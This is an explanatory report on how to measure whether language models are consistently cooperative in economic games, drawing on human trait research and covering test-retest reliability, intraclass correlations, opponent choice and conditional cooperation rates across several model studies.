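# Measuring Whether a Language Model Is Consistently Cooperative: Reliability Across Runs, Prompts and Games

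## What it means to call a model cooperative

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue a text. Economists have long used short games with money at stake to study how people share, trust and cooperate, and researchers now use the same games to study language models. The researcher writes out the rules, asks the model for a move, records the answer and repeats the process. The researcher then uses the results to describe the model as, for example, cooperative, fair or aggressive.

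Calling model X cooperative is a prediction that goes beyond a result such as "model X cooperated in 80 of 100 plays." The prediction applies to new runs, where a run is one complete, independent play of a game with no earlier plays in the model's context. If the model's rate is steady, another hundred runs should give about 80 again, and chance alone would seldom push the count below 72 or above 88. The prediction also applies to new wordings. A wording is the particular text that presents a game, including its story, labels and layout, and two wordings are payoff-equivalent when they give the same options and payoffs. A cooperative model should still cooperate when a payoff-equivalent wording replaces the two prisoners of the usual story with two cyclists. The prediction extends to other games too, so model X should also be generous compared with other models when it divides a sum of money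 or pays into a common fund.

People who rely on the claim that a model is cooperative mostly need it to hold across different wordings and games. A firm that lets a model bargain with suppliers will never show it the text of the original experiment, and neither will an engineer who sets several models to work on a shared budget or a social scientist who uses models as stand-ins for human participants. Consistency across runs of the same text is the easiest to check, but it matters least to these users.

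*Cooperativeness* here means a supposed lasting tendency to accept a loss, or forgo a gain, so that others benefit. A *trait* is a tendency that differs between subjects and appears across occasions and situations. The *subject* is whatever the researcher measures, which for language models is a model version together with its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation) and its sampling settings (which control how random the choice of each next word is). These definitions don't depend on motives, so a model can have a high cooperation rate whether or not anything in it resembles concern for the other player.

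### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below, in Norwegian kroner, come from a survey of the Norwegian population that Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) analysed in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 800 each | 0 for you, 1,200 for the partner |
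| You defect | 1,200 for you, 0 for the partner | 400 each |

Defecting earns a player 400 kroner more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. But if both defect, each gets 400 kroner instead of the 800 they would each get by cooperating. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which a player earns the most by defecting while the partner cooperates, less when both cooperate, still less when both defect, and the least by cooperating while the partner defects.

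The other four games have many variants. These are the versions that Claessens, Sibley and colleagues (2023) used in *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*, a study of 991 New Zealanders.

- Public goods game: four players hold 100 points each and put any number of them into a common project. The project doubles the points and pays them out equally, so each contributed point returns half a point to the contributor. If everyone gives everything, all end with 200. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 250.
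- Dictator game: one player divides 100 points between themselves and a second player, who has no say.
- Ultimatum game: one player proposes a division of 100 points, and the other states the lowest offer they will accept. If the offer is lower, both get nothing.
- Trust game: both players start with 50 points. The first may send all 50 to the second, in which case they triple to 150. The second then returns as many of the 150 as they like.

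All of these are one-shot games between anonymous players. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a selfish player may cooperate to avoid retaliation, so cooperation is weaker evidence of willingness to accept a lower payoff. Even in one-shot games, other motives can affect choices, and these motives differ by game. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may come from fear of rejection, and sending points in the trust game is partly a gamble on a stranger. The dictator game is the least affected of the five, since the giver gains nothing by giving and has no response to fear.

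### Reliability and validity

Classical test theory, the standard starting point for measurement in psychology, writes every score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a subject would get over endless repetitions of the same test. The error is whatever made this particular result differ from that average. If error is unrelated to the true score, the variances add up too, and reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

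reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

If the true cooperation rates of a group of models have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their variance is 0.04. Suppose a researcher estimates each rate from ten runs. For a model that cooperates half the time, the error variance is 0.25 / 10, or 0.025. If the other models have similar error variances, the reliability is 0.04 / 0.065, or about 0.62. With a hundred runs per model, it rises to 0.94. In practice, researchers can't observe true scores, so they give the same test to the same subjects twice and measure how well the two sets of scores agree. They often report this test-retest reliability as an intraclass correlation, which is the variance between subjects divided by the total variance.

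Reliability in this sense concerns differences between subjects. If every model on the list cooperates in every run, the test gives perfectly repeatable results but has no reliability, because the models don't differ. The true score is also specific to the test, and it reflects the trait only if the test is a good one. Suppose the word "prisoner" nudges a model towards defecting. This effect recurs in every run of that wording, so it is part of the true score and more runs won't remove it. A researcher can therefore run one wording ten thousand times and report a reliability close to 1 without learning anything about how the models behave under a second wording.

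A score is valid if it measures what it is intended to measure. A common check is whether it agrees with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity) and not with measures of different qualities (discriminant validity). Validity requires reliability, as Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*. In the classical equation, the expected correlation between two scores equals the correlation between the true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two games each have a reliability of 0.6, their scores can be expected to correlate at about 0.6 at most, even when the same tendency drives both.

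### The human studies behind the trait idea

The idea that cooperativeness is a trait comes from research on people. The best-known paper is *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, by Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014). In biology, a phenotype is an organism's observable characteristics. The study collected game decisions from over 1,400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People who gave more in one cooperation game tended to give more in the others, and the tendency persisted when participants came back after an average of 124 days. It was not correlated with willingness to pay to punish people who broke a norm.

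Binder and colleagues cite a retest correlation of 0.36 after 124 days. Play in different games was also correlated. For example, Reigstad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the public goods and dictator games in their own American sample, which they describe as quantitatively similar to the value in the 2014 data. Associations with behaviour outside the games were weaker. The smallest significant correlation between game play and real-life cooperation in the 2014 data was 0.15, which Claessens, Kelly and colleagues (2022) used to choose the sample size for *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*.

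Reigstad and colleagues then repeated the analysis with more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. These are some of their correlations:

| Games | Country | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator and public goods | United States | 582 | 0.31 |
| Dictator and public goods | Norway | 605 | 0.22 |
| Dictator and public goods | Austria | 320 | 0.13 |
| Dictator and public goods | Sweden | 199 | 0.12 |
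| Public goods and prisoner's dilemma | Norway | 456 | 0.13 |
| Dictator and prisoner's dilemma | Norway | 915 | 0.05 |

Nearly all the correlations are positive, and nearly all are small. The last is not distinguishable from zero. Timing may be part of the reason, since the Norwegians played the prisoner's dilemma about four months after the dictator and public goods games. But they also played a second dictator game, with a punishment option, in the same wave as the prisoner's dilemma, and those two correlated at only 0.12. The two dictator games, played four months apart, correlated at 0.25.

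If scores in both games followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that a player in the more generous half in one game has a 57% chance of being in the more generous half in the other, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The chance would be 60% at a correlation of 0.31 and under 52% at 0.05.

Reigstad and colleagues' paper seems to offer better evidence of stability over time, though one of its measures overstates that stability. They sorted people by their choices in the dictator and public goods games and looked at how those people played later. The groups still differed in the second wave. Norwegians who had given nothing in both games cooperated at a rate of about 30% (21% for the corresponding Americans), against roughly 50% for those who had given some but not all. The paper also gives each person a stability score, which is one minus the absolute difference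 between their average decisions on the two occasions, all on a scale from 0 to 1. About 71% of people scored above 0.67, which the paper classes as high stability. However, about 56% would have done so if everyone had picked a number between 0 and 1 at random both times, and a population that always gives half would score a perfect 1 even though its members don't differ. Calling a set of models consistent because their averages barely move has the same problem.

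Later work gives stronger evidence that cooperation and punishment are separate than that cooperative decisions correlate strongly with one another. Claessens and colleagues found that, among their 991 New Zealanders, most pairs of cooperative decisions correlated at between 0.08 and 0.29, and punishing decisions correlated with each other at between 0.11 and 0.49. Correlations between the two groups were mostly absent or negative. Two underlying dimensions accounted for 44% of the variance in decisions, and the rest came from the individual games and noise. Chierchia, Lesemann and colleagues (2017), in *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, found the same two dimensions using twelve measures. In the ultimatum game, rejecting offers belonged to the punishment dimension and making generous offers to the cooperation dimension, so a single "ultimatum score" for a model would mix two things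 that are unrelated in people.

Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*. They had 176 people make decisions in ten situations, each presented as an everyday story. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cyclists ahead of the pack decided who would ride into the wind. Generosity, trust, trustworthiness and a few other prosocial choices were correlated with one another, but punishment was separate, even though the stories, payoffs and setting differed from those of the 2014 experiment. They also note that the second dimension changed considerably when they added ultimatum offers to the statistical analysis, so its exact content depends on which games the researcher includes.

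Studies of humans disagree on how steady a single person is within one game. Rostovtseva and colleagues asked for each decision three times, with a different partner each time, and got intraclass correlations from 0.52 (trustworthiness) to 0.82 (generosity). Binder and colleagues cite retest values of 0.57 to 0.63 for games played six weeks apart, and judge that both these and the 0.36 fall short of what psychologists require of a diagnostic test for individuals. Safra, Lettinga and colleagues (2022) found a far lower intraclass correlation, 0.11, in *Variability in repeated economic games*. They analyzed 154 participants, who played 16 trust games in each of ten sessions over three weeks. A short trust questionnaire that the same people filled in at the start and the end had a retest correlation of 0.62.

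That 0.11 deserves some caution. The partners were computer programs, the screen stated the probability (65 to 80%) that each would share, and participants rated their wish to play from 1 to 9. The ratings may reflect willingness to gamble more than trust in people. Averaging over all ten sessions also strengthened the link with the questionnaire only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.22, although removing so much noise should have strengthened it a lot.

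Unreliable measurement can partly explain why the games correlate so weakly. If each game has a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.22 corresponds to about 0.37 between the true scores. If the reliability is 0.36, it corresponds to about 0.61. But the 0.36 estimate spans four months in which people may really have changed, so it is too low for two games played on the same day. Under either assumption, a good part of what people do in one game is specific to that game.

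Choices in economic games have correlated only weakly with attitudes and behaviour outside the laboratory. In the climate study, Claessens, Kelly and colleagues combined the cooperative decisions of 897 New Zealanders into one score, which correlated at 0.10 with self-reported sacrifices for the environment and at 0.16 with belief in climate change. The games took place in the same months and the same national survey as those of the larger New Zealand study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Binder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between dictator giving and a questionnaire on helping, and a weaker match for punishment. Safra and colleagues cite a review by Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez that put the average correlation between economic games and social behaviour in the field at 0.14. The correlation in Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's own experiment was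 0.03.

Psychologists and economists have set a low standard for calling cooperativeness a human trait. They have accepted correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between different cooperation games, and of about 0.4 to 0.6 between repeats of one game weeks or months apart. Correlations of this size are useful for comparing groups of hundreds of people, but they are poor for predicting what one person will do in one new situation. Calling a particular model cooperative is also a prediction about an individual.

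### Why the idea may not carry over to models

Claessens, Kelly and colleagues point to evidence that cooperative behaviour in people is partly heritable, and upbringing, reputation and habit presumably explain much of the rest. Reigstad and colleagues concede that games cannot separate genetic from environmental influences, but both kinds of influence act on one continuous individual. A model has no life history in this sense. Its behaviour comes from training on text by many writers, followed by further training that makes some kinds of answer more frequent. This might produce a general tendency to cooperate, or it might equally produce a habit of giving the approved answer to one famous puzzle, the prisoner's dilemma. Textbooks have covered that game for decades, so a model's training text very probably includes it many times, together with commentary on the right move.

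A researcher can also reset a model, so repeating a test shows less about a model than about a person. If a person plays the same way 124 days later, that is evidence of a stable trait, because their mood, income and memory have had time to change. A model version that its developer hasn't changed has the same weights on day 124 as on day 1, and every run starts from the same state. Apart from sampling noise, its behavior on the two dates is almost guaranteed to match, so the match is little evidence of a trait. Harder tests for a model change the wording, the game or the model version.

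A system prompt can cast the same model as a charity worker or a ruthless commodities trader, and the model will write plausible lines for both. People can act too, but participants in the human studies were making decisions about their own money. The New Zealanders took home an average bonus of about 25 dollars on top of their fee. For a model, the payoffs are usually just numbers in a text. This report therefore treats the model and its system prompt together as the subject of measurement. If the cooperation rate falls sharply under a new prompt, one can say either that the trait belonged to the character or that there was no trait. The choice is partly a matter of wording, but a buyer who plans to write their own system prompt should want to know about the drop in either case.

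The last difficulty is sample size. Estimating a correlation between games takes many subjects. The human studies have hundreds, but a comparison of language models may include only ten, several of them successive versions from the same company. Even if all ten were independent, an observed correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

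## Choosing the subject, the games and the score

Before collecting data, a researcher has to decide what to test, what goal to give it, whom it will play and how to turn its moves into a score. Some of these decisions can move a model's cooperation rate from 100% to zero.

### The subject

A model's name is not enough to identify a subject. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma 50 times and defected every time. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played four one-shot games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperated about half the time in three of them.

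Pal and colleagues set the temperature, the main sampling setting, to 0 and asked for a single letter without explanation. Tewolde and colleagues set it to 1 and asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and give a probability for each option, which a program used to draw the move. In some of its written reasoning, GPT-4o identified the option with the highest payoff whatever the others did, but still spread its probabilities to "stay unpredictable". Some of its cooperation was therefore probably a by-product of randomizing. The payoffs also differed, so these two studies alone can't show which difference mattered most.

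A full description of the subject therefore needs:

- The dated version. Developers release successive versions under one name. Tewolde and colleagues specify the GPT-4o of May 13, 2024, while Pal and colleagues give only the name.
- The system prompt. Pal and colleagues used three words, "Follow specified goals", which may by themselves make a model more responsive to any goal that comes later.
- The sampling settings. Temperature 0 does not remove all variation. At that setting, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 28 of 50 trials with identical text.
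- The reasoning setting, meaning how much working the model does before it answers. Tewolde and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning and treated the two as separate subjects. Pal and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, so it could work through the problem before giving its one letter, but GPT-4o had to answer at once.
- Any goal or character that the researcher assigns, whether it stands in the system prompt or in the text of the game.

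Assigning the subject a personality does not determine how it will play. *When Numbers Start Talking*, a 2026 study of messages between models, gave some models selfish personalities. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of selfish DeepSeek-V3 players still cooperated in at least 88% of final-round decisions when they could exchange only numerical messages, but in 18% when they could write in ordinary language.

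For a buyer, the right subject is the one they'll deploy, with the same version, prompt and settings.

### The goal

Because a model's points don't turn into money, the researcher has to decide whether to supply a reason to pursue them at all.

In the prompts for CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues told the player that its objective was to maximize its total points. CoopEval is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for arrangements that could make it in selfish players' interest to cooperate. The instruction fits that purpose because the prisoner's dilemma is a dilemma only if the payoffs capture everything the player wants.

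The benchmark covers six subjects: Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from Alibaba. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game with simultaneous moves, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5 and the one who names the lower number gains at the other's expense. Every combination of subjects played each game three times. They then played the games again with an added mechanism: repeated play with the same partner, changing partners who could see each other's records, a mediator that moved for the players who delegated to it, or contracts that transferred points.

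Without any mechanism, every subject except GPT-4o almost always defected. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07. It rose to 0.59 with repeated play and 0.80 with contracts. In the unmodified games, no subject considered trust or the good of the group in its written reasoning, apart from Gemini with reasoning in a few answers.

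That baseline cannot show the models' dispositions, because developers train them to follow instructions and the instruction here was selfish. A model that would share freely without the instruction, but obeys it, gets the same score as one with no inclination to share. Pal and colleagues offer a partial check, because they ran the same games with and without an explicit goal. Each entry below is the number of cooperative choices in 50 trials.

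| Model | One-shot game | First round of a repeated game | The same, plus "Maximize your own number of points." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 41 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The added sentence changed no payoff, yet it made three models that had mostly or always cooperated stop cooperating entirely. That supports the obedience reading. The one-shot column is evidence against it, because three models always defected there without any instruction to maximize, so the goal sentence alone probably doesn't explain the low baseline in CoopEval. Still, the one-shot text defines the player's reward as the points it receives, which hints at a goal, and the system prompt includes an instruction to follow goals. Neither study has a condition without such a hint.

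The practical solution is to run the games under several goals, such as no stated goal, own points and joint points, and to report the results for each separately. This also protects reliability, which drops sharply if nearly every subject scores zero under a selfish goal. Cooperative instructions cause the same problem by pushing nearly every score to the maximum. When the prompt included "Think about fair outcomes", all five models cooperated in all 50 first rounds.

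### The opponents

A copy of the subject is the easiest opponent to arrange, but it reveals the least. A model that always cooperates and one that cooperates until the first defection both score 100% against themselves. Pairs of different models can have the same problem. Pal and colleagues paired their five models with one another and with copies for ten rounds, and told them in the prompt that the game would last at least that long. Every model cooperated in every round, although the five react very differently once a partner defects.

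A pool of different models gives more variety but makes the score depend on which models are in it. It also makes payoffs a poor substitute for cooperation rates. In the unmodified CoopEval games, GPT-4o was the most cooperative subject but had the worst payoff. It averaged −0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, because it sometimes cooperated with players that defected.

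Fixed strategies are simple programs that give every subject the same opponent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compares 25 models, uses thirteen fixed strategies for this reason. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. No single strategy is enough, because tit-for-tat never defects against a subject that always cooperates, so the researcher doesn't learn how that subject responds to defection. An opponent that always defects gives the subject no cooperation to return.

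An opponent that chooses at random exposes the subject to both cooperation and defection. Pal and colleagues describe an earlier study by Fontana and colleagues in which three models each played 100 rounds against an opponent that cooperated with a preset probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did not retaliate even when the opponent cooperated less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 stopped cooperating unless the opponent always cooperated. The weakness of a random opponent is that it doesn't respond to the subject's moves, so a model that works this out does best for itself by defecting. A sensible design uses several fixed opponents and reports the result against each.

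### Mean rates and conditional rates

The usual score is the share of rounds in which the subject cooperates (C) rather than defects (D). In an invented example, model A ignores its partner and cooperates in about four rounds out of five, while model B plays tit-for-tat.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's partner | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
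| Model A | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| B's partner | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Model B | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C |

Both models cooperate 80% of the time, and even their sequences of moves are identical. But A keeps giving to a partner that never gives back, and B returns whatever it got. Two conditional scores separate them:

cooperation after cooperation = share of rounds in which the subject cooperates, among rounds that follow cooperation by the partner

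cooperation after defection = the same share, among rounds that follow defection by the partner

Model B scores 7 out of 7 after cooperation and 0 out of 2 after defection. Model A scores 7 out of 9 after defection and has no score after cooperation, because its partner never cooperated. Splitting the rounds this way can leave very few observations for a score. A model that chose by coin toss after each defection would score 0 out of 2 a quarter of the time, so the researcher needs many more rounds, or opponents that defect more often.

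Pal and colleagues avoid this shortage by asking about each situation directly. Their prompt describes the previous round and asks for the next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. The payoffs were 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defected alone. These are the cooperative choices out of 50 after each outcome, with no goal sentence:

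| Model | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

The models differ only after a defection. GPT-4o never resumes cooperation, while Claude always does unless its partner has just exploited it. In people, cooperating and punishing are separate tendencies, so it's safer to report the two conditional scores separately than to average them.

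In the direct method, the model reads about a past that it did not produce, and its answer can depend on how much of that past it sees. With one round of history, Claude always cooperated after mutual cooperation. With two rounds, it always defected after mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the earlier round. A report of conditional scores should state how many past rounds the prompt included.

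### When a cooperation rate should change

A cooperative trait need not produce a constant rate of cooperation. A generous person gives less when giving costs more, but may still give more than someone else at every price. A change is *payoff-relevant* if it alters the options, the payoffs, the chance of meeting again or what the players know about these. It is *payoff-irrelevant* if it alters none of them, such as a switch to a payoff-equivalent wording. A consistent cooperator should respond to payoff-relevant changes in a sensible direction and ignore payoff-irrelevant ones. A goal sentence fits neither type because it changes the subject being tested and leaves the game the same.

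A selfish player has more reason to cooperate when the players are more likely to meet again. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability *w*, so that it lasts 1/*w* rounds on average, and the partner cooperates until the player first defects, then always defects. With Pal and colleagues' payoffs, steady cooperation earns an expected 3/*w* points, while steady defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. At *w* = 0.01, cooperation earns 300 points on average and defection earns 104. At *w* = 0.5, both earn 6, so a selfish player no longer gains by cooperating.

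Pal and colleagues added a sentence stating *w*, the chance of the game ending, and tried 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. GPT-5 adjusted as expected. After it alone had defected, it returned to cooperation in 43, 42, 39 and 9 of 50 trials at those four values. Gemini cooperated less often in the first round as *w* rose, although two tables in the paper's supplement disagree about whether its rate at 0.5 was 20% or 46%. Claude did not react, which leaves it open to exploitation. A partner that defects every round against Claude's strategy earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which is better than the steady 3 from mutual cooperation in any game that might end. After Llama alone had defected, it cooperated in 49 of 50 trials without the sentence and in none with it, whatever the value of *w*, even though a 1% chance of ending hardly changes the incentives.

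They also varied the cost of cooperating from 0 to 10 points while the partner's benefit stayed at 10. As the cost rose from 1 to 9, Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 46 to 5 out of 50, and GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 49 to 24. Claude's choices were identical at every cost below 10. Llama's cooperation after only its partner had defected fell from 43 at a cost of 1 to 5 at a cost of 5, then rose to 47 at a cost of 10, where cooperating no longer benefits the pair.

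Whether players know which round is the last also affects their incentives. When the prompt said the game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated to the end, although both always defected in the one-shot game, which has the same incentives as a known last round. They may have been repaying nine rounds of cooperation, or they may have failed to notice that no rounds remained. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, reports that its models cooperated in 89 to 95% of valid answers through round 15. That would contradict standard theory if the players had known round 15 was the last, but the prompts never disclosed it, so the paper no longer treats the result as a departure from self-interest.

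Evidence is mixed on whether language models cooperate less when their partners change. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models stayed highly cooperative or cooperated more when partners changed, with Microsoft's Phi going from 28% to 50%. In CoopEval, by contrast, the average payoff fell from 0.59 with a fixed partner to 0.32 or 0.23 with changing ones, depending on how much of the partners' history the models saw. The CoopEval models were told to maximize points, which may have made them more alert to the difference.

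In Pal and colleagues' experiments, the change closest to payoff-irrelevant was adding the sentence "Play like a pro," which gives no information about the game but may hint at a competitive style. First-round choices barely changed, and all five models still cooperated every time after mutual cooperation. But after a round in which only the model had defected, Claude's cooperation fell from 50 to 5 out of 50 and Llama's from 49 to 0. A test that recorded only first moves would have shown little effect on any of the five models.

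## Repeating the same test: runs, dates and model versions

Before changing the prompt, a researcher can repeat the whole test unchanged. With people, that means inviting them back. With a language model, the researcher can run the test again, repeat it on a later date, or try it on another version of the model, using each method to answer a different question.

The quickest way to repeat a test is to collect a second batch of runs from the same prompt in the same session. If the two batches disagree, the cause is the random choice of words or small numerical differences between the machines that run the model. If they agree, the batches were large enough to estimate the model's cooperation rate for that prompt precisely.

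A researcher can also send the prompt weeks later to the same endpoint, which is the address and model name through which a company's servers accept requests. Comparing the new results with the earlier ones helps show whether the company has changed the model or how it serves it.

Repeating the test on the model's successor is the hardest of the three. A successor has new weights, so strictly it is a new subject, and a different score doesn't make the old one wrong. But if the scores agree, that is better evidence of a lasting tendency than agreement across runs or dates, because the tendency has survived another round of training.

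*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) groups new runs and unannounced updates under test-retest reliability, and treats version changes separately, as an issue with no parallel in human testing. Also separating repeat runs from tests on different dates makes it easier to find the cause when results disagree.

### Deriving the intraclass correlation

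Liu, Hong and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, a guide for brain-imaging researchers, derive the intraclass correlation (ICC) from a simple equation for a single score. For language models it reads:

score of model j in run i = overall mean + b(j) + w(i, j)

Here b(j) is the difference between model j's long-run average and the average of all models, and w(i, j) is whatever made this run differ from model j's own average. Call their variances B and W. If the two parts are unrelated, a single score has variance B + W. Two runs of the same model share b(j) but have separate values of w, so their covariance is B. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the expected correlation between two runs of the same model:

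ICC = B / (B + W)

With k runs per model, the researcher estimates W by averaging the variances within the models. The variance of the models' mean scores overestimates B, because each mean still contains noise with a variance of W / k, so the researcher subtracts W / k. If the result is negative, the models differ no more than noise would make them differ, and researchers usually treat B as zero.

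Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation coefficient, can miss a change that affects every subject equally. Suppose four models cooperate in 20, 40, 60 and 80% of rounds in March, and in 40, 60, 80 and 100% in June. Pearson's r between the two months is 1, because the June scores lie on a straight line against the March scores, yet every model has become 20 points more cooperative. The ICC counts this shift as disagreement within each model and comes to 0.74. Some versions of the ICC, called "consistency" versions, first remove the average difference between occasions and would also give 1 here, so a researcher has to state which version they used. A shared shift can come from something as minor as a change in the program that reads the models' answers.

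### How many runs a test needs

In this invented example, each run is a ten-round game, scored by the share of rounds in which the model cooperated. The run-to-run variance is 0.01, so a typical run lands about 10 percentage points from the model's own average. In one set of models, the between-model variance is 0.04, so the models' true rates typically differ from the group average by 20 points. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.80. In another set, the true rates typically differ from the group average by only about 1 point, a variance of 0.0001. With the same run-to-run variance, the ICC is 0.0001 / 0.0101, or 0.01.

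Averaging n runs divides the noise variance by n:

reliability of the average of n runs = B / (B + W / n)

| Runs per model | Varied set | Near-identical set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 400 | above 0.99 | 0.80 |

The near-identical models need about 400 runs each to reach the reliability that the varied models have after one. The game, prompt and noise are the same in both columns, so "this game has a reliability of 0.80" is incomplete without specifying the set of models tested. The figure can't be carried over to another set.

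This also makes the ICC easy to inflate. Suppose nine near-identical models cooperate in about 80% of rounds, and the researcher adds a tenth that cooperates in 20%, with the same run-to-run noise. The ICC of a single run rises from 0.01 to about 0.78. The test can now distinguish the tenth model from the rest, but it ranks the other nine no better than before.

Running a test 400 times is usually affordable. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) puts the list price of 2,000 ten-round games at between 4 and 67 US dollars per model. The runs may still not be worth buying, because few decisions depend on a difference of one percentage point.

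Adding runs can't fully make up for testing too few models. An ICC is an estimate, and Liu and colleagues give a formula for its uncertainty. If ten models with two runs each yield an ICC of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.40 to 0.94. With ten runs each, it narrows to 0.58 to 0.92, and with a hundred runs each, only to 0.60 to 0.91. Fifty models with ten runs each would give 0.72 to 0.86. The formula assumes a large sample, so the figures for ten models are rough. Researchers often omit the interval. Of eleven brain-imaging articles that Liu and colleagues reviewed, only two drew clearly valid conclusions from their ICCs.

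### Why the run is the unit

Fifty games of ten rounds produce 500 moves, but these are not 500 independent observations. In a repeated game, the model's input for each move includes the earlier rounds, so one early defection can change every later move.

In the extreme case, a model picks its first move at random in each of 50 ten-round games and repeats it to the end, so the 500 moves contain only 50 independent observations. If the model opens with cooperation half the time, the standard error of its cooperation rate is about 7 percentage points, but treating all 500 moves as independent gives about 2. More generally, a game of m rounds with an average correlation of r between them carries as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent rounds. With a correlation of 0.3, ten rounds carry less information than three independent ones.

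Han and colleagues found that Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 made the same move in all ten rounds in about 60% of their games, compared with about 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is partly because each player was told at the start that it was cooperative or selfish and kept that description throughout. But all five models in the study also tended to repeat their own previous move more strongly than they responded to their partner's, although the difference was small for Claude.

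When a model plays a copy of itself, the two players' moves also depend on each other, so the pair counts as one run. Han and colleagues therefore estimated uncertainty by resampling whole games, keeping both players and all ten rounds together. A researcher who resamples single moves will get confidence intervals that are too narrow, and will probably report differences between models that do not appear in a second batch of games.

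### Steady answers and variable reasoning

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) also treats the run as the unit. Four openly downloadable models from 2024 played 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves at temperature 0.7, with 15 runs per condition for the smallest model and 10 for the others. The prompt named the game, called the actions Cooperate and Defect, and told each player to maximize its own payoff.

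The models answered with a single word, after reasoning step by step, or after reasoning that the prompt described as private. The score is the distance from mutual defection. It is 0 when both players defect in every round and 2 when both cooperate in every round. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation across runs.

| Model | Single word | Step-by-step reasoning | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
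| Llama 3 8B | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.44 ± 0.75 | 0.84 ± 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.29 | 1.34 ± 0.54 |

With single-word answers, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run. Reasoning made most of them far less consistent. For Qwen2.5 32B with step-by-step reasoning, the standard deviation is larger than the mean on a scale that starts at 0, so most of its runs probably ended near full defection and a few near full cooperation. This is probably because each piece of reasoning is a long, randomly sampled text, so two runs can diverge in the first round and then build on different histories. Llama 3 70B was still consistent with step-by-step reasoning, defecting almost every time.

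The ICC calculated from these means and standard deviations is above 0.99 for single-word answers, about 0.17 for step-by-step reasoning and about 0.27 for private reasoning. With only four models, the 0.17 is compatible with any value from 0 to about 0.7. Still, the same four models playing the same game can look almost perfectly reliable or quite unreliable depending on how they are allowed to answer.

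The near-perfect value for single-word answers also depends entirely on Llama 3 8B, which defected while the other models cooperated. Without it, B and W are both zero and the ICC is undefined. Ten identical runs are also weaker evidence of a fixed rule than they seem, because a model with a one-in-four chance of breaking the pattern on each run would still follow it ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

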